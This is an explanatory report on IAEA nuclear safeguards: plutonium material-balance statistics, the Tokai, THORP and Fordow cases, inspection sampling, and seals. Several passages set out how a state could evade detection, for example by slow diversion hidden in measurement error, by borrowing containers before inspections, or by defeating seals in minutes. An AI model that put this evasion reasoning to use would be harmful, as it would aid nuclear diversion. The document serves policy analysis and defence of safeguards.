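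The operator uses all these errors to calculate the standard error of MUF, written σMUF. This is the typical distance between MUF and zero when nothing is missing, and about two-thirds of results would then fall within it. If the individual errors are independent, σMUF is the square root of the sum of their squares. In the example above, suppose the errors are 2 kg for receipts, 2 kg for shipments and 1 kg for the two stocktakings together. The squares sum to 9, so σMUF is 3 kg and a MUF of 1.4 kg is unremarkable.

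In the 1970s, the IAEA used operating experience to set values for the standard error that each type of plant should be able to achieve, as a share of the material in the balance. The IAEA still listed the same values in 2022:

| Type of plant | Expected standard error |
|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% |
| Uranium reprocessing | 0.8% |
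| Plutonium reprocessing | 1.0% |
| Separate scrap store | 4% |
| Separate waste store | 25% |

Safeguards agreements require operators' measurements to meet the latest international standards or be equivalent in quality. Without this rule, a state planning a diversion would have a reason to keep poor instruments, because a larger standard error can hide a larger loss.

### What a 1% error can hide

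Rokkasho's design capacity is 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 8,000 kg of plutonium. Shirley Johnson, who formerly led the IAEA's safeguards project there, calculates in *The Safeguards at Reprocessing Plants under a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty* (2009) that a 1% error at such a plant comes to 80 kg of plutonium, or ten significant quantities.

The IAEA has to decide how large a MUF should trigger an alarm. If it treated every positive result as suspicious, half of all honest balances would cause an investigation. An outside expert group that advises the IAEA recommended a false-alarm rate below 5% and a 90 to 95% probability of detecting a diversion. Raising the probability of detection with the same instruments also raises the number of false alarms. False alarms interrupt production, and Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators who get too many may ignore them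 or switch the system off.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, an honest plant's MUF will exceed 1.645 standard errors in 5% of balances. At the example plant, this puts the alarm level at 132 kg. A true loss of exactly 132 kg would trigger the alarm only half the time, since measurement error is as likely to lower the result as to raise it. To give a 95% chance of an alarm, the loss must be another 1.645 standard errors larger:

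Loss detectable with 95% probability = 3.29 × σMUF = 3.29 × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

This is about 33 significant quantities. Losing one significant quantity, 8 kg, would move the expected MUF by only a tenth of a standard error and raise the chance of an alarm to about 6%, from 5% if nothing were missing.

The same formula gives the largest plant for which an annual balance would be enough. With a 1% error, the IAEA could detect a loss of 8 kg with 95% probability only if no more than about 243 kg of plutonium passed through the plant between stocktakings. Japan's older reprocessing plant, at Tokai, separated 259 kg in 2004, according to *Data*, a summary of the country's plutonium stocks by the Japanese citizens' group CNIC. Even that small plant was slightly over the limit for a yearly balance.

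A state could exploit this without forging any records. Suppose it removed 2 kg of plutonium a month from the example plant and truthfully reported the resulting MUF. By the end of the year it would have taken 24 kg, or three significant quantities, and the chance of an alarm would be about 9%. Inspectors who repeated the operator's measurements would find them correct. The state could also reduce the MUF by falsifying entries, for example by overstating the plutonium in its waste, but inspectors' own samples might then expose it.

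The IAEA also adds up MUF over successive periods, because repeated losses accumulate while random errors partly cancel. After nine years, the state in the example would have taken 216 kg. If each year's error were independent, the standard error of the nine-year total would be 240 kg, so the loss would have grown from 0.3 to 0.9 standard errors, still well short of the 3.29 needed. If the error were systematic and the same every year, the standard error would grow to 720 kg, so the loss would stay at 0.3 standard errors.

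### Balancing more often

With more frequent balances, less material passes through the plant between stocktakings. If the example plant runs for 50 weeks a year, it handles 160 kg of plutonium a week. A standard error of one per cent is then 1.6 kg, and 3.29 standard errors come to 5.3 kg, less than one significant quantity.

Limiting false alarms would reduce this gain. If each balance had a 5% chance of a false alarm, 50 balances a year would produce two or three. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% over the year, the IAEA would have to set the weekly alarm threshold at about 3.1 standard errors. The detectable loss would then be 7.6 kg, still just below 8 kg. A weekly balance would also cover fewer batches, so random errors would cancel less and a 1% error would be harder to achieve than over a year.

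A larger obstacle is that stocktaking at a big plant requires a shutdown and takes about a week. With near-real-time accountancy, the operator keeps the plant running and, at an agreed moment, measures or estimates the plutonium in each tank, column and evaporator. The IAEA soon receives these figures, with the uncertainty of each, and can draw up a balance.

The stock still in the equipment can then become the main source of error. Kuperman and colleagues report an uncertainty of 6% for a system at Rokkasho that measures fairly pure mixtures of uranium and plutonium. If the equipment contains 100 kg of plutonium at each weekly balance, a 6% uncertainty means an error of 6 kg in both the opening and closing stocks. If these errors are independent, the standard error of the weekly MUF rises from 1.6 kg to 8.6 kg, and the detectable loss rises to 28 kg. A constant bias in the measurements would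 do less harm, because the balance depends on the difference between the two stocks.

Systematic errors in measuring what enters and leaves do not cancel in this way. If the inlet tank reads 1% high, MUF will be 1.6 kg too high every week and 80 kg too high over the year, the same as with a single annual balance. A state that took 8 kg over the year would add only 160 g a week to this. Frequent checks therefore work best against abrupt diversion. They may reveal a slow diversion that starts partway through, since the weekly results would shift, but one that began when the plant opened would look like part of the bias.

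### Tokai and THORP

Plants in Japan and Britain have run into these problems. The main source for the figures is *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005) by Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group. Lyman is a critic of current safeguards. His later paper with Kuperman and Sokolow repeats most of the figures but builds on his earlier work, so it is not independent confirmation.

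The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility in Tokai made reactor fuel from mixed uranium and plutonium oxides. Soon after it opened in 1988, staff noticed that powder was sticking inside the gloveboxes. The operator, PNC, worked with the US laboratory at Los Alamos on a system to measure the powder in place, but the measurements had an uncertainty of about 15%. By 1994, material unaccounted for (MUF) had reached about 69 kg of plutonium. Even if all of it was stuck in the gloveboxes, the measurement uncertainty left about 10 kg in doubt, which is more than one significant quantity.

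The IAEA wanted PNC to cut open the gloveboxes, remove the powder and measure it properly. PNC resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, made the discrepancy public in 1994. PNC then shut the plant, spent $100 million on replacing old gloveboxes, and announced in November 1996 that MUF was below 10 kg. Although the accounts had shown the discrepancy years earlier, the operator was slow to do the expensive work needed to explain it. The IAEA's goal is to detect a diversion of such material within one month.

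Tokai also stored scrap from decades of fuel research, which press reports said contained 100 to 150 kg of plutonium. Moisture and other impurities interfered with the neutron measurements, and the error for heavily contaminated scrap was 10 to 50%. At 10%, the standard error for 150 kg would be 15 kg, and the IAEA would need a loss of 49 kg to have a 95% chance of detecting it. In 1998 the IAEA announced that PNC would spend five years making the scrap more uniform so that laboratories could analyse it accurately. Neither Lyman in 2005 nor Kuperman and colleagues in 2014 could find out how the work had gone.

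In January 2003 Japan announced that its Tokai reprocessing plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than the spent fuel was supposed to contain. This was a shipper/receiver difference, the gap between what a sender declares and what the recipient measures. Reactor operators had calculated the plutonium content from how the fuel was used, and nobody had measured it before the fuel reached the plant. Ehinger and Johnson note that studies of Tokai's records found biases specific to each type of reactor. PNNL, a US national laboratory, listed an accurate way to measure plutonium in spent fuel among the needs of future, larger plants.

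A few months later, Japan reduced the unexplained amount to 59 kg. It attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal cladding and 29 kg to the decay of plutonium into americium. Lyman objects that these figures look too precise, since plutonium in cladding and liquid waste is hard to measure and the original composition of the fuel was uncertain. He reports that the earlier figure of 206 kg was nearly 3% of all the plutonium the plant had processed, which would make the remaining 59 kg just under 1%. The IAEA expects about that much measurement error at a reprocessing plant, but 59 kg is still more than seven significant quantities.

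The third case was an actual loss from the process. At the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield in England, a pipe began to leak around mid-2004. By the time staff found the leak in April 2005, 83.4 cubic metres of dissolved fuel had escaped. According to Lyman, it contained 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium (nearly 24 significant quantities). In February 2005, the operator, British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), had described the plant's statistical measurement systems as "the most advanced in the world" while defending a separate MUF of 29.6 kg at Sellafield.

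Several safety instruments were faulty, and the first warning of the leak came from the accounts, when BNFL's safeguards department noticed an abnormal shipper/receiver difference in March 2005. But the leak had been running for about eight months by then, and staff needed another month to confirm it. Inspectors from Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, had the same one-month detection goal as the IAEA and apparently did not find the leak any sooner.

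The leak's location may explain part of the delay. The pipe fed one of the two tanks where the plant first measured its plutonium, so the missing solution had never entered the measured balance of the chemical process. The loss could appear only as a gap between the amount of plutonium calculated at the reactors and the amount measured at the plant, and some gap was normal. BNFL said afterwards that its accounts were designed to provide overall balances, not to track material closer to real time. Yet in 2001 BNFL and Euratom staff had jointly described near-real-time accountancy at THORP as "fully operational". Lyman calls this claim a bluff. A less severe reading is that the system existed but did not cover the place where the pipe failed.

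THORP shows that an operator can overlook a very large loss for months when the comparison that would reveal it is imprecise. It is only a partial test of whether safeguards would catch a diversion. Nobody was falsifying records, which should have made the loss easier to find, but the solution stayed inside the plant, so guards and exit monitors had no removal to detect.

### Miller's critique and the replies

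Marvin Miller, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 1990 that the IAEA could not meet its detection goals at large plutonium plants. The Nuclear Control Institute published his paper, *Are IAEA Safeguards on Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?* According to Lyman, Miller calculated that with annual stocktaking and a 1% error, the smallest loss the IAEA could reliably detect at Rokkasho was 246 kg. This is the calculation above, but with an annual throughput nearer 7,500 kg than 8,000 kg.

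Miller thought the IAEA should judge safeguards by whether they meet its detection goals. He argued that the whole system would lose credibility if the IAEA could not detect the loss of one significant quantity. National accounting systems might also be too lax to deter theft by a plant's own staff. This matters because an insider working for a terrorist group might need only enough plutonium for one or two weapons, whereas a state might want a larger arsenal.

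The IAEA had already accepted that accountancy alone could not meet the goal at such plants. For a time it used a looser target, the accountancy verification goal, based on the loss that a plant's instruments could realistically detect. The 1991 Safeguards Criteria no longer mentioned this target. Some people took its removal as a sign of stricter standards, but Lyman suspects the change helped conceal how little conventional accountancy could detect.

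The designers of the safeguards at Rokkasho accept this arithmetic. Ehinger and Johnson write that everyone had "always recognized" that the measurements would be too insensitive to detect the diversion of one significant quantity. Johnson said in 2006 that even an error of 0.7 to 0.8% would leave the system far from the goal. By the formula above, a 0.7% error on 8,000 kg gives a detectable loss of about 184 kg, or 23 significant quantities. Ehinger and Johnson respond to Miller that the IAEA can make up for this weakness with other checks.

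The IAEA began work on Rokkasho in 1987. From 1988 to 1992, more than 50 specialists from five countries, the European Commission and the IAEA met in a forum known as LASCAR to discuss how to safeguard a plant of that size. They recommended near-real-time accountancy, automatic monitoring, seals and cameras wherever possible, and an on-site laboratory. They also wanted the IAEA to see the design early, because adding equipment to a finished plant had been difficult at Tokai.

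The IAEA identified nearly 100 vessels that mattered for safeguards and took part in calibrating them. Inspectors followed three complete calibration runs for the most important vessels. The operator built scale models of the extraction columns and the plutonium evaporator to work out how to estimate the contents of the real equipment during operation. The sampling system could not take enough samples from different tanks at once for a full monthly check, so the IAEA planned smaller checks about every ten days. It timed these for when most of the plutonium was in tanks that inspectors could verify.

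The plant also has more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems and about 70 cameras. The instruments track, among other things, the level, density and temperature of solutions as they move through the plant. If solution leaves one tank, a matching amount should arrive in another, and inspectors can ask about an unexplained change before the next balance. Somebody trying to hide a diversion would have to make the readings from several vessels agree. Inspectors at Karlsruhe had used paper charts from 25 tanks in the same way, and Ehinger and Johnson judge that falsifying many of them consistently would have taken great effort.

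These methods can reveal suspicious operations even when the balance is too imprecise to prove a loss, but like seals and cameras, they don't produce a figure comparable with MUF. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote in 1995 that near-real-time accountancy might still not detect the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium a year from a plant of Rokkasho's size. In that case, the IAEA would have to demonstrate that other methods could detect diversion with high confidence, or accept that it could not safeguard such a plant to the same standard as smaller ones. Neither Johnson's explanation of why extra measures are needed nor the description of the equipment at Rokkasho shows that other methods can do this.

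Miller had named three improvements that could change his conclusion. One was more accurate measurement in the chemical process, but the IAEA's expected error for plutonium reprocessing was still 1% in 2022. Another was better measurement of plutonium in waste. New neutron counters helped with clean, uniform material but performed poorly on contaminated mixtures. The third was weekly near-real-time accountancy. The IAEA introduced this method at the Tokai reprocessing plant in 1991 and obtained quicker assessments of the monthly MUF. But the operator lacked reliable figures for its measurement errors, which are needed to judge whether a given MUF is unusual. Some of the plutonium in pipes and pumps could also still only be estimated.

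Kuperman and colleagues concluded from this record that countries should not build or expand fuel-cycle plants until safeguards can meet their stated goals, especially where a government's intentions are in doubt. They also wrote that Rokkasho had not yet adopted the additional measures Johnson called for. This claim appears to conflict with the equipment and checks that Ehinger and Johnson describe, unless it refers only to the short-notice random inspections Johnson had suggested. Kuperman and colleagues have a stronger case on measurement, because Johnson gives much the same figures.

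Ehinger and Johnson also note that Rokkasho had unusually favourable conditions. Japan helped pay for the safeguards, and the team that designed them considered open cooperation between the IAEA, the state and the operator the most important factor in their success. Even so, the IAEA had to share its laboratory there and use the operator's sampling system, which meant developing extra equipment to confirm that nobody had tampered with the samples. Ehinger and Johnson recommend that each party have its own instruments wherever possible. Despite the automation at Rokkasho, they consider the observations of well-trained inspectors inside the plant its most valuable safeguards resource.

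## Inspector visits: testing the books by sample

IAEA inspectors seldom have time to measure everything in a store or plant. Comprehensive safeguards agreements limit routine inspection of a reactor or sealed store to 50 person-days a year (a person-day is one inspector's access for up to eight hours). For a plant that processes plutonium, the limit is at least 450 person-days. Inspectors therefore audit the accounts, count the items and measure only a random sample of them.

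### From the ledger to the shelf

The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection if the site handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere. According to the IAEA's (2014) guide for national authorities, the operator should have ready the general ledger, a list of every item in stock, and source documents such as shipping papers and measurement results. Inspectors start by checking that the ledger agrees with the reports the state has sent to the IAEA, and that the source documents support the ledger. Some mismatches have innocent causes, such as a plant that updates its system overnight and so may not have the latest delivery in its ledger yet.

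At a research reactor, inspectors also read the operating logbook and the records of what the operator irradiated and for how long. These records help them look for misuse, which a correct fuel list would not reveal.

Inspectors then take the stock list into the store, where they count the items and check their numbers and locations. They group similar items, such as all the containers of one kind of oxide, into what the IAEA calls a stratum, and choose at random which items to measure. The list may have several levels, so an inspector might select a box of fuel bundles, ask for the list of its contents, and then select individual rods.

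Inspectors can measure many items on the spot with portable instruments. For laboratory analysis, the operator takes a small sample while inspectors watch. The sample has to represent the whole, so a badly mixed powder could give a misleading result even if everyone is honest. Part of the sample often stays at the plant under an IAEA seal until the laboratory reports a satisfactory result.

Inspectors also compare the building with the design the state has declared, usually once a year. They walk through it with the drawings and look for pipes, hatches or openings that the drawings omit, since material could leave through these without passing a measurement point. They may measure rooms with a laser. At a new plant, they may photograph the moulds for the concrete before builders fill them, because the inside of a wall is hard to check afterwards. The IAEA also keeps a list of each plant's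 essential equipment, and the operator must report changes to it in advance.

### Empty, half-empty and slightly short

The IAEA calls a significant difference between the declared and measured contents of an item a defect. It distinguishes three sizes, which call for different instruments:

| Defect | What has happened | Ways to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Gross | All or most of the declared material is missing | Handheld radiation detector; viewing device for spent fuel under water |
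| Partial | Some of the material is missing and some remains | Neutron counter; gamma-ray imaging of spent fuel |
| Bias | Only a small fraction is missing | Accurate weighing and chemical analysis |

A test for gross defects gives a yes-or-no answer. A handheld detector, for example, can show whether a container gives off the radiation expected of plutonium. A half-empty container could pass this test, because the remaining plutonium still radiates.

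To find a partial defect, inspectors have to estimate how much nuclear material an item contains. Some plutonium isotopes split spontaneously, and each fission can release several neutrons almost simultaneously. A neutron coincidence counter counts neutrons that arrive close together and subtracts chance coincidences. Inspectors convert the remaining count into a mass of plutonium, using known standards and a separate gamma-ray measurement of the isotopes present. For spent fuel, they can place a ring-shaped detector around an assembly and produce an image that shows if even one fuel pin is missing.

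Such instruments can miss a small shortfall because of measurement error, so the IAEA relies on chemical analysis to find bias defects. In one method for plutonium, its laboratory in Seibersdorf, Austria, measures the number of electrons exchanged in a controlled reaction, which depends on the amount of plutonium in the sample. For uranium, inspectors can use a portable system called COMPUCEA to measure concentration and enrichment at the plant, without waiting for samples to reach Austria.

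### How many containers to check

Suppose a store holds 400 containers, each with 2 kg of plutonium. A state that wants one significant quantity, 8 kg, could empty four of them and leave the records unchanged. Inspectors have to choose enough containers to have a good chance of including at least one of the four.

If they check n containers out of N, any particular container escapes with probability 1 − n/N. If the state has falsified d containers, the chance that all of them escape is roughly (1 − n/N)^d. The IAEA sets this equal to β, the chance of missing them all that it is willing to accept, and solves for n:

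n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

For a 90% chance of detection, β is 0.1:

n = 400 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)) ≈ 175

The IAEA rounds any fraction up, giving 176 checks. A 50% chance of detection requires 64 checks and a 20% chance requires 22. The IAEA commonly uses these three probabilities and calls them high, medium and low. The formula is a slight approximation, since inspectors do not check the same container twice. The exact chance of missing all four with 176 checks is 9.7%.

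The state could also take a little from each of many containers, which changes the number of checks:

| How the state takes 8 kg | Falsified containers | Checks for 90% detection | Checks for 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the plutonium from each | 4 | 176 | 64 |
| Half from each | 8 | 101 | 34 |
| A tenth from each | 40 | 23 | 7 |

Spreading the theft across more containers makes inspectors more likely to select a falsified one, but they need a more precise instrument to detect the smaller amount missing from it. The IAEA therefore divides the sample among several methods and makes as few of the most precise measurements as possible. In this store, inspectors could weigh and chemically analyse 23 containers, put another 78 in a neutron counter and test the other 75 with a handheld detector. This gives a 90% chance of detection for all three rows of the table, because the more precise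 methods also find the larger defects.

The number of checks grows with the size of the store, because inspectors are looking for a fixed number of falsified items and must check the same share of the stock however large it is. An opinion poll estimates a proportion instead, so a poll of a large country needs hardly more people than a poll of a small one. With 4,000 such containers, four emptied ones would still be enough for a bomb, and a 90% chance of detecting the theft would take 1,751 checks.

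These results depend on the sample being random. If the operator could predict which containers inspectors would choose, or put the empty ones out of reach, inspectors might find nothing even with a large sample. In its guide, the IAEA asks operators to arrange stores so that inspectors can reach every item.

The formula also assumes each check is never wrong. If an instrument recognised an emptied container only four times out of five, 176 checks would give about an 82% chance of detection instead of 90%.

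Another assumption is that every container in the stratum holds the same amount. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines what happens when the amounts vary and the state empties as few containers as possible. In the example, if three containers held 2.7 kg each, the state would need to empty only those three. Inspectors would then have to check 215 containers for a 90% chance of finding at least one of them.

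Repeated visits can make up for a smaller sample. If the state leaves the four empty containers in place and inspectors draw a new random sample each month with a 50% chance of detection, they have a 94% chance of finding at least one within four visits. But three months pass between the first visit and the fourth, far longer than a fully prepared state would need to convert the oxide. A lower level of checking therefore gives up some timeliness even if the state is likely to be caught eventually. (Intact seals can spare inspectors much of this repeated measurement.)

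### Comparing two sets of measurements

A state could take so little from each container that no single measurement would reveal it. Suppose it removed 20 g, or 1%, from each of the 400 containers, again 8 kg in total. If the random error of each comparison were 2%, or 40 g, a 20 g shortfall in one container would not stand out.

Inspectors can learn more by comparing their results with the operator's across the whole sample. If they measured 25 containers, the random error of the average difference would fall to 8 g, and an average shortfall of 20 g would be 2.5 times that error. Projecting the shortfall onto all 400 containers gives an estimated total of 8 kg, with a standard error of 3.2 kg. The IAEA calls this projected difference the D statistic. A significant result warrants investigation but does not prove theft, because an instrument that reads 1% too high or too low would produce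 the same pattern.

The comparison also helps with a weakness in the material balance. A state can keep material unaccounted for (MUF) looking normal by leaving the old figures in its books after removing material. The IAEA can recalculate MUF using its inspectors' measurements instead of the operator's. A loss should affect the recalculated figure whatever the state wrote in its records, although the IAEA has to use the operator's figures for any stratum its inspectors did not measure.

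### Borrowed material and other deceptions

Besides falsifying records, a state could replace missing items with dummies. A dummy with the right number on it would pass an item count, and one containing depleted uranium would also be heavy and slightly radioactive. Inspectors have to select the dummy for measurement and look for radiation specific to the declared material to expose it.

Random sampling does not protect against borrowing, because the borrowed containers hold real plutonium. Suppose a state has removed four containers from one store. Before an inspection, it could bring in four from a second store, relabel them to match the missing ones, and return them afterwards. When inspectors visited the second store a week later, they would find nothing missing there either.

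The IAEA can address this with simultaneous inspections, in which teams visit both sites at once or close together in time. It may choose sites of the same type, such as reactors that use the same fuel, or sites linked by the movement of material, such as a fuel plant and a reactor. The drawback is that the IAEA needs more inspectors on the same day.

At fuel fabrication plants, the IAEA can instead make short-notice random inspections. The operator sends details of production, deliveries and planned shipments to a secure electronic mailbox, normally every day. It must keep the listed items on site for an agreed period, usually one to three working days. The IAEA chooses its inspection dates at random and typically gives less than 48 or even 24 hours' notice. The operator therefore has to commit to its figures before it knows whether inspectors will check them, and has little time to bring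 in borrowed material.

This gives the IAEA a chance to check any transfer without watching every one. Suppose a plant works 250 days a year, keeps each batch for two days and receives five random visits. Only about 4% of the year's batches would be present during any of the visits, so a single false entry would probably escape detection. If the state had to falsify the entries for 20 batches spread over the year, the chance that at least one of them was present during a visit would be about 56%. Inspectors would still have to select that batch and recognise the defect.

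The IAEA gives no notice of an unannounced inspection, and inspectors may hand over the written notification at the gate. The IAEA warns that these inspections take preparation. Some countries' laws require a government official to attend every inspection, and several states have changed their laws so that someone at the plant can stand in until the official arrives. The IAEA and the operator may also hold trial runs to see whether inspectors can get in within the agreed time.

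Operators can benefit too. At one group of reactor sites, inspectors once had to be present throughout every transfer of spent fuel to dry storage. If the equipment broke down, they had to wait or leave and return later. The IAEA replaced their continuous presence with cameras, remote monitoring and unannounced visits, so the operator no longer had to wait for inspectors before moving fuel.

The standard agreement lets the IAEA make only a portion of its routine inspections unannounced. Unannounced inspections are particularly useful at enrichment plants, where an operator might be able to change how the centrifuges are connected and restore the declared arrangement before a scheduled visit. At centrifuge plants that declare enrichment of 5% or less, the IAEA has a special form of unannounced access to the centrifuge halls. Inspectors look at the equipment, measure radiation and take samples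 there, partly to check that nobody has enriched uranium beyond the declared level.

### Fordow, January 2023

Iran was already openly enriching uranium to 60% at its underground Fordow plant when inspectors on an unannounced visit discovered a change in the equipment. The plant had two cascades, each a group of 166 IR-6 centrifuges joined by pipes to enrich uranium in stages. In November 2022 Iran declared that it would connect the two cascades and feed them uranium enriched to up to 5% to produce uranium enriched to up to 60%. The IAEA confirmed this arrangement on 22 November and told Iran three days later that it would inspect the plant more often and more intensively.

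In an unannounced inspection on 21 January 2023, inspectors found that the cascades were connected in a way "substantially different" from what Iran had described, though they were still using the declared feed to make the declared product, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023). Iran then told the IAEA that it had made the change on 16 January, after another unannounced inspection earlier that day. One cascade had modified pipework that made such changes easier.

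Inspectors found the change by comparing the equipment with the declared design. An audit might have missed it, because the declared enrichment of the feed and product had stayed the same. On 23 January the IAEA wrote to Iran that its failure to report the change in advance was inconsistent with Article 45 of its safeguards agreement. Iran supplied an updated design declaration two days later, and inspectors checked the plant against it. The change meant that the IAEA had been applying checks designed for a different arrangement, though it did not in itself show that Iran had diverted uranium.

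Inspectors took environmental samples at Fordow on 22 January, the day after the unannounced visit. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, quoting the IAEA, reported that the samples contained particles of uranium enriched to as much as 83.7%. Uranium for weapons is typically enriched to about 90%. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington advocacy institute, adds in *Iran Enriched Uranium to Near Atomic-Weapons Grade, IAEA Confirms* (2023) that inspectors collected the samples during a monthly inspection and that the IAEA observed no corresponding stockpile. The particles therefore showed that some uranium had been enriched above the declared level, but not that Iran had accumulated a useful quantity of it.

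The South African news outlet Daily Maverick reported that Iran told the IAEA that "unintended fluctuations in enrichment levels may have occurred" during the transition. The timing fits this explanation, because the IAEA identified the particles after Iran had changed the connections. Daily Maverick noted that such spikes can be accidental but this one was relatively large. The IAEA was still discussing the particles' origin with Iran when it reported the result at the end of February 2023.

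In The New Arab's *Iran slams UN nuclear watchdog chief Rafael Grossi after centrifuge report*, an Iranian official also objects to the finding about the cascades, calling its release to the media "unprofessional and unacceptable".

The two unannounced inspections were only five days apart, and Iran said it reconnected the cascades just after the first. Inspectors found the change on the second visit, on 21 January, because the new connections were still in place. If Iran had restored the declared arrangement before then, inspectors would have seen nothing wrong with the pipework, although they might still have detected the higher enrichment from particles.

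## Seals and cameras: watching material between visits

Inspectors see a plant only during their visits, even when they arrive without notice. To learn what happens between visits, the IAEA leaves seals on containers, hatches and valves, cameras above stores and ponds, and detectors along the routes that nuclear material takes. According to the IAEA's 2011 equipment manual, the seals are meant to provide evidence of tampering, not physical protection.

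### Examining a seal

Inspectors have to check the enclosure around the material as well as the seal and its attachment, and the enclosure can be the hardest part. For example, they cannot see the underside of a spent-fuel cask unless the operator lifts it. According to the IAEA's glossary, they can instead run a seal between the cask and an immovable object. If that seal is intact at the next visit, the cask has not moved and nobody needs to look underneath. For other containers, the IAEA has a laser scanner that maps the cracks, pits and dents on part of the surface. If somebody has cut the metal and welded it shut again, the new map should not match the old one.

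Inspectors need to check both whether anyone has opened the seal and whether it is the same one they left, because an undamaged copy is no evidence that the original stayed closed. Each type of seal therefore needs one feature that shows whether it has been opened and another that identifies the individual seal and is too irregular to reproduce.

### Types of seal

The IAEA's standard seal since the 1960s has been a metal cap about the size of a coin. Richter (2008), in *Containment and Surveillance*, traces it to a US Internal Revenue Service seal that the IAEA was using by 1966. Brookhaven National Laboratory later developed soldering techniques to make it harder to tamper with. To close the seal, an inspector passes a wire around the item, threads it into the metal base and snaps on the cap. Random scratches and smears of solder inside the cap identify each seal. To remove the seal, an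 inspector checks the wire and the enclosure, cuts the wire and takes the seal to Vienna, where staff compare the markings with earlier images.

The metal cap seal is cheap, and inspectors can attach or remove it quickly, which limits their exposure to radiation. But each check uses up a seal, and around 2011 staff in Vienna were examining about 20,000 a year, largely by eye. The staff reach a result only after the inspector has left the site. If they find a counterfeit, they know that somebody could have reached the material, but they don't know when.

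Inspectors can check a fibre-optic seal called COBRA on the spot. It has a cable of many plastic fibres instead of a wire, and closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random. When an inspector shines a light through the cable, the fibre ends form a pattern of bright and dark points, which a camera records. At the next visit the inspector takes a second picture and compares the two. A newer version also has reflective metal particles scattered in its plastic body, which appear in the same picture. The IAEA says in a safeguards brochure that it installs about 2,000 COBRA seals a year, typically alongside metal caps.

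The IAEA can seal a container under water by replacing one of the bolts in its lid with a sealing bolt. The sealing bolt contains a random arrangement of metal discs and a part that breaks if anyone tries to remove the bolt. An ultrasonic reader sends pulses through the bolt and records the pattern of echoes. It can still identify the bolt after that part has broken, so inspectors can tell a damaged original from a substitute. These bolts are suited to spent fuel because they withstand radiation and can last for decades.

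These seals are passive, meaning they have no electronics to monitor the loop. They can show that somebody opened a container but not when, how often or for how long. Active seals keep a log of openings. The IAEA's first active seal, VACOSS, dates from the late 1970s and has since been replaced by the Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS). An EOSS seal sends a pulse of light around a fibre-optic loop about eight times a second and records the date, time and duration of every opening, so the operator can open a store for ordinary work and inspectors can later compare the log with the operator's declarations. Plant staff can attach the seal themselves, as long as an inspector verifies it before anyone detaches it. The main batteries last two years.

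The newest type of seal is as simple as a metal cap, but inspectors can check it on site. The IAEA's *Small Device, Big Effect* describes this field verifiable passive seal, which has an aluminium and polycarbonate body with a unique pattern etched into its surface. An inspector attaches it without tools and takes three reference photographs with a special reader. On a later visit, the inspector photographs it again with the same kind of reader and can see immediately whether the images match. The IAEA planned to expand the seal's use from 2023 and eventually replace all the metal caps.

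| Seal | What identifies it | How the IAEA checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Metal cap | Scratches and solder inside the cap | Removes it and compares images in Vienna |
| COBRA | Randomly cut fibres; particles in the body | Photographs the light pattern on site |
| Ultrasonic bolt | Random arrangement of metal discs | Reads the echoes on site, including under water |
| EOSS | Secret keys stored in the electronics | Reads the log on site or remotely |
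| Field verifiable passive seal | Pattern etched into the surface | Compares photographs on site |

In 2021 the IAEA verified about 27,900 seals, more than 17,000 of them passive. It puts many seals on its own equipment, such as cameras and instrument cabinets, which it leaves unattended in buildings owned by the inspected state.

### The Los Alamos tests

Roger Johnston's Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory spent years testing whether people could defeat seals. The team counted a seal as defeated only if someone opened it and left it, or a substitute, in a condition that would pass inspection, so simply tearing it off did not count. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reported that the team had defeated every seal it tested, quickly and with simple methods.

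By 2006 the team had studied 244 designs in detail, from cheap mechanical seals to electronic ones, and had developed 393 attacks. Each trial involved one well-practised person working alone. Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals*, gives these figures for the fastest attack on each design:

| Measure | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
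| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

The times to devise an attack do not include practice, which often took much longer. A seal's price was only very weakly correlated (0.10) with the time needed to defeat it. The most expensive seal cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest, but each extra dollar added only about 0.3 seconds. Johnston wrote that seals for nuclear use were vulnerable too, though he gave no separate figures for them.

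The evidence for these attacks varied in strength. For 7% of them, the team ran rigorous blind tests with people who used or inspected the seal. For another 7%, such people examined attacked seals less formally and noticed nothing. Together, these groups include about 55 attacks. For 52%, users agreed after a demonstration or briefing that the attack would work. For the remaining 34%, the team had no users to consult and relied on its own experience. The results therefore show that many seals were weak, but not how often trained IAEA inspectors would miss an attack.

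Johnston and Maerli (2003), in *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards*, argue that the IAEA faces a harder problem than most users of seals. A company or government usually seals its own property, in its own building, against a thief with modest means. The IAEA seals a state's property in the state's building to guard against the state itself, which may be able to call on experts in electronics, encryption and covert entry. Yet the IAEA had adopted the metal cap seal and one other from domestic US use. Staff at US national laboratories said the seals were modified first, but Johnston and Maerli found the changes very minor.

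If this argument is right, a determined state could do at least as well as the Los Alamos team. But a seal's strength depends partly on how people use it. Johnston judged that 60% of the attacks had simple, inexpensive countermeasures, which more often involved changing the installation and inspection procedures than the seal itself. Another 27% had feasible countermeasures that were harder or more expensive, and the remaining 13% had no practical countermeasure. He also recommended training inspectors with samples of attacked seals to show them what to look for. The IAEA also pairs seals with other measures, so that a state would have to defeat both.

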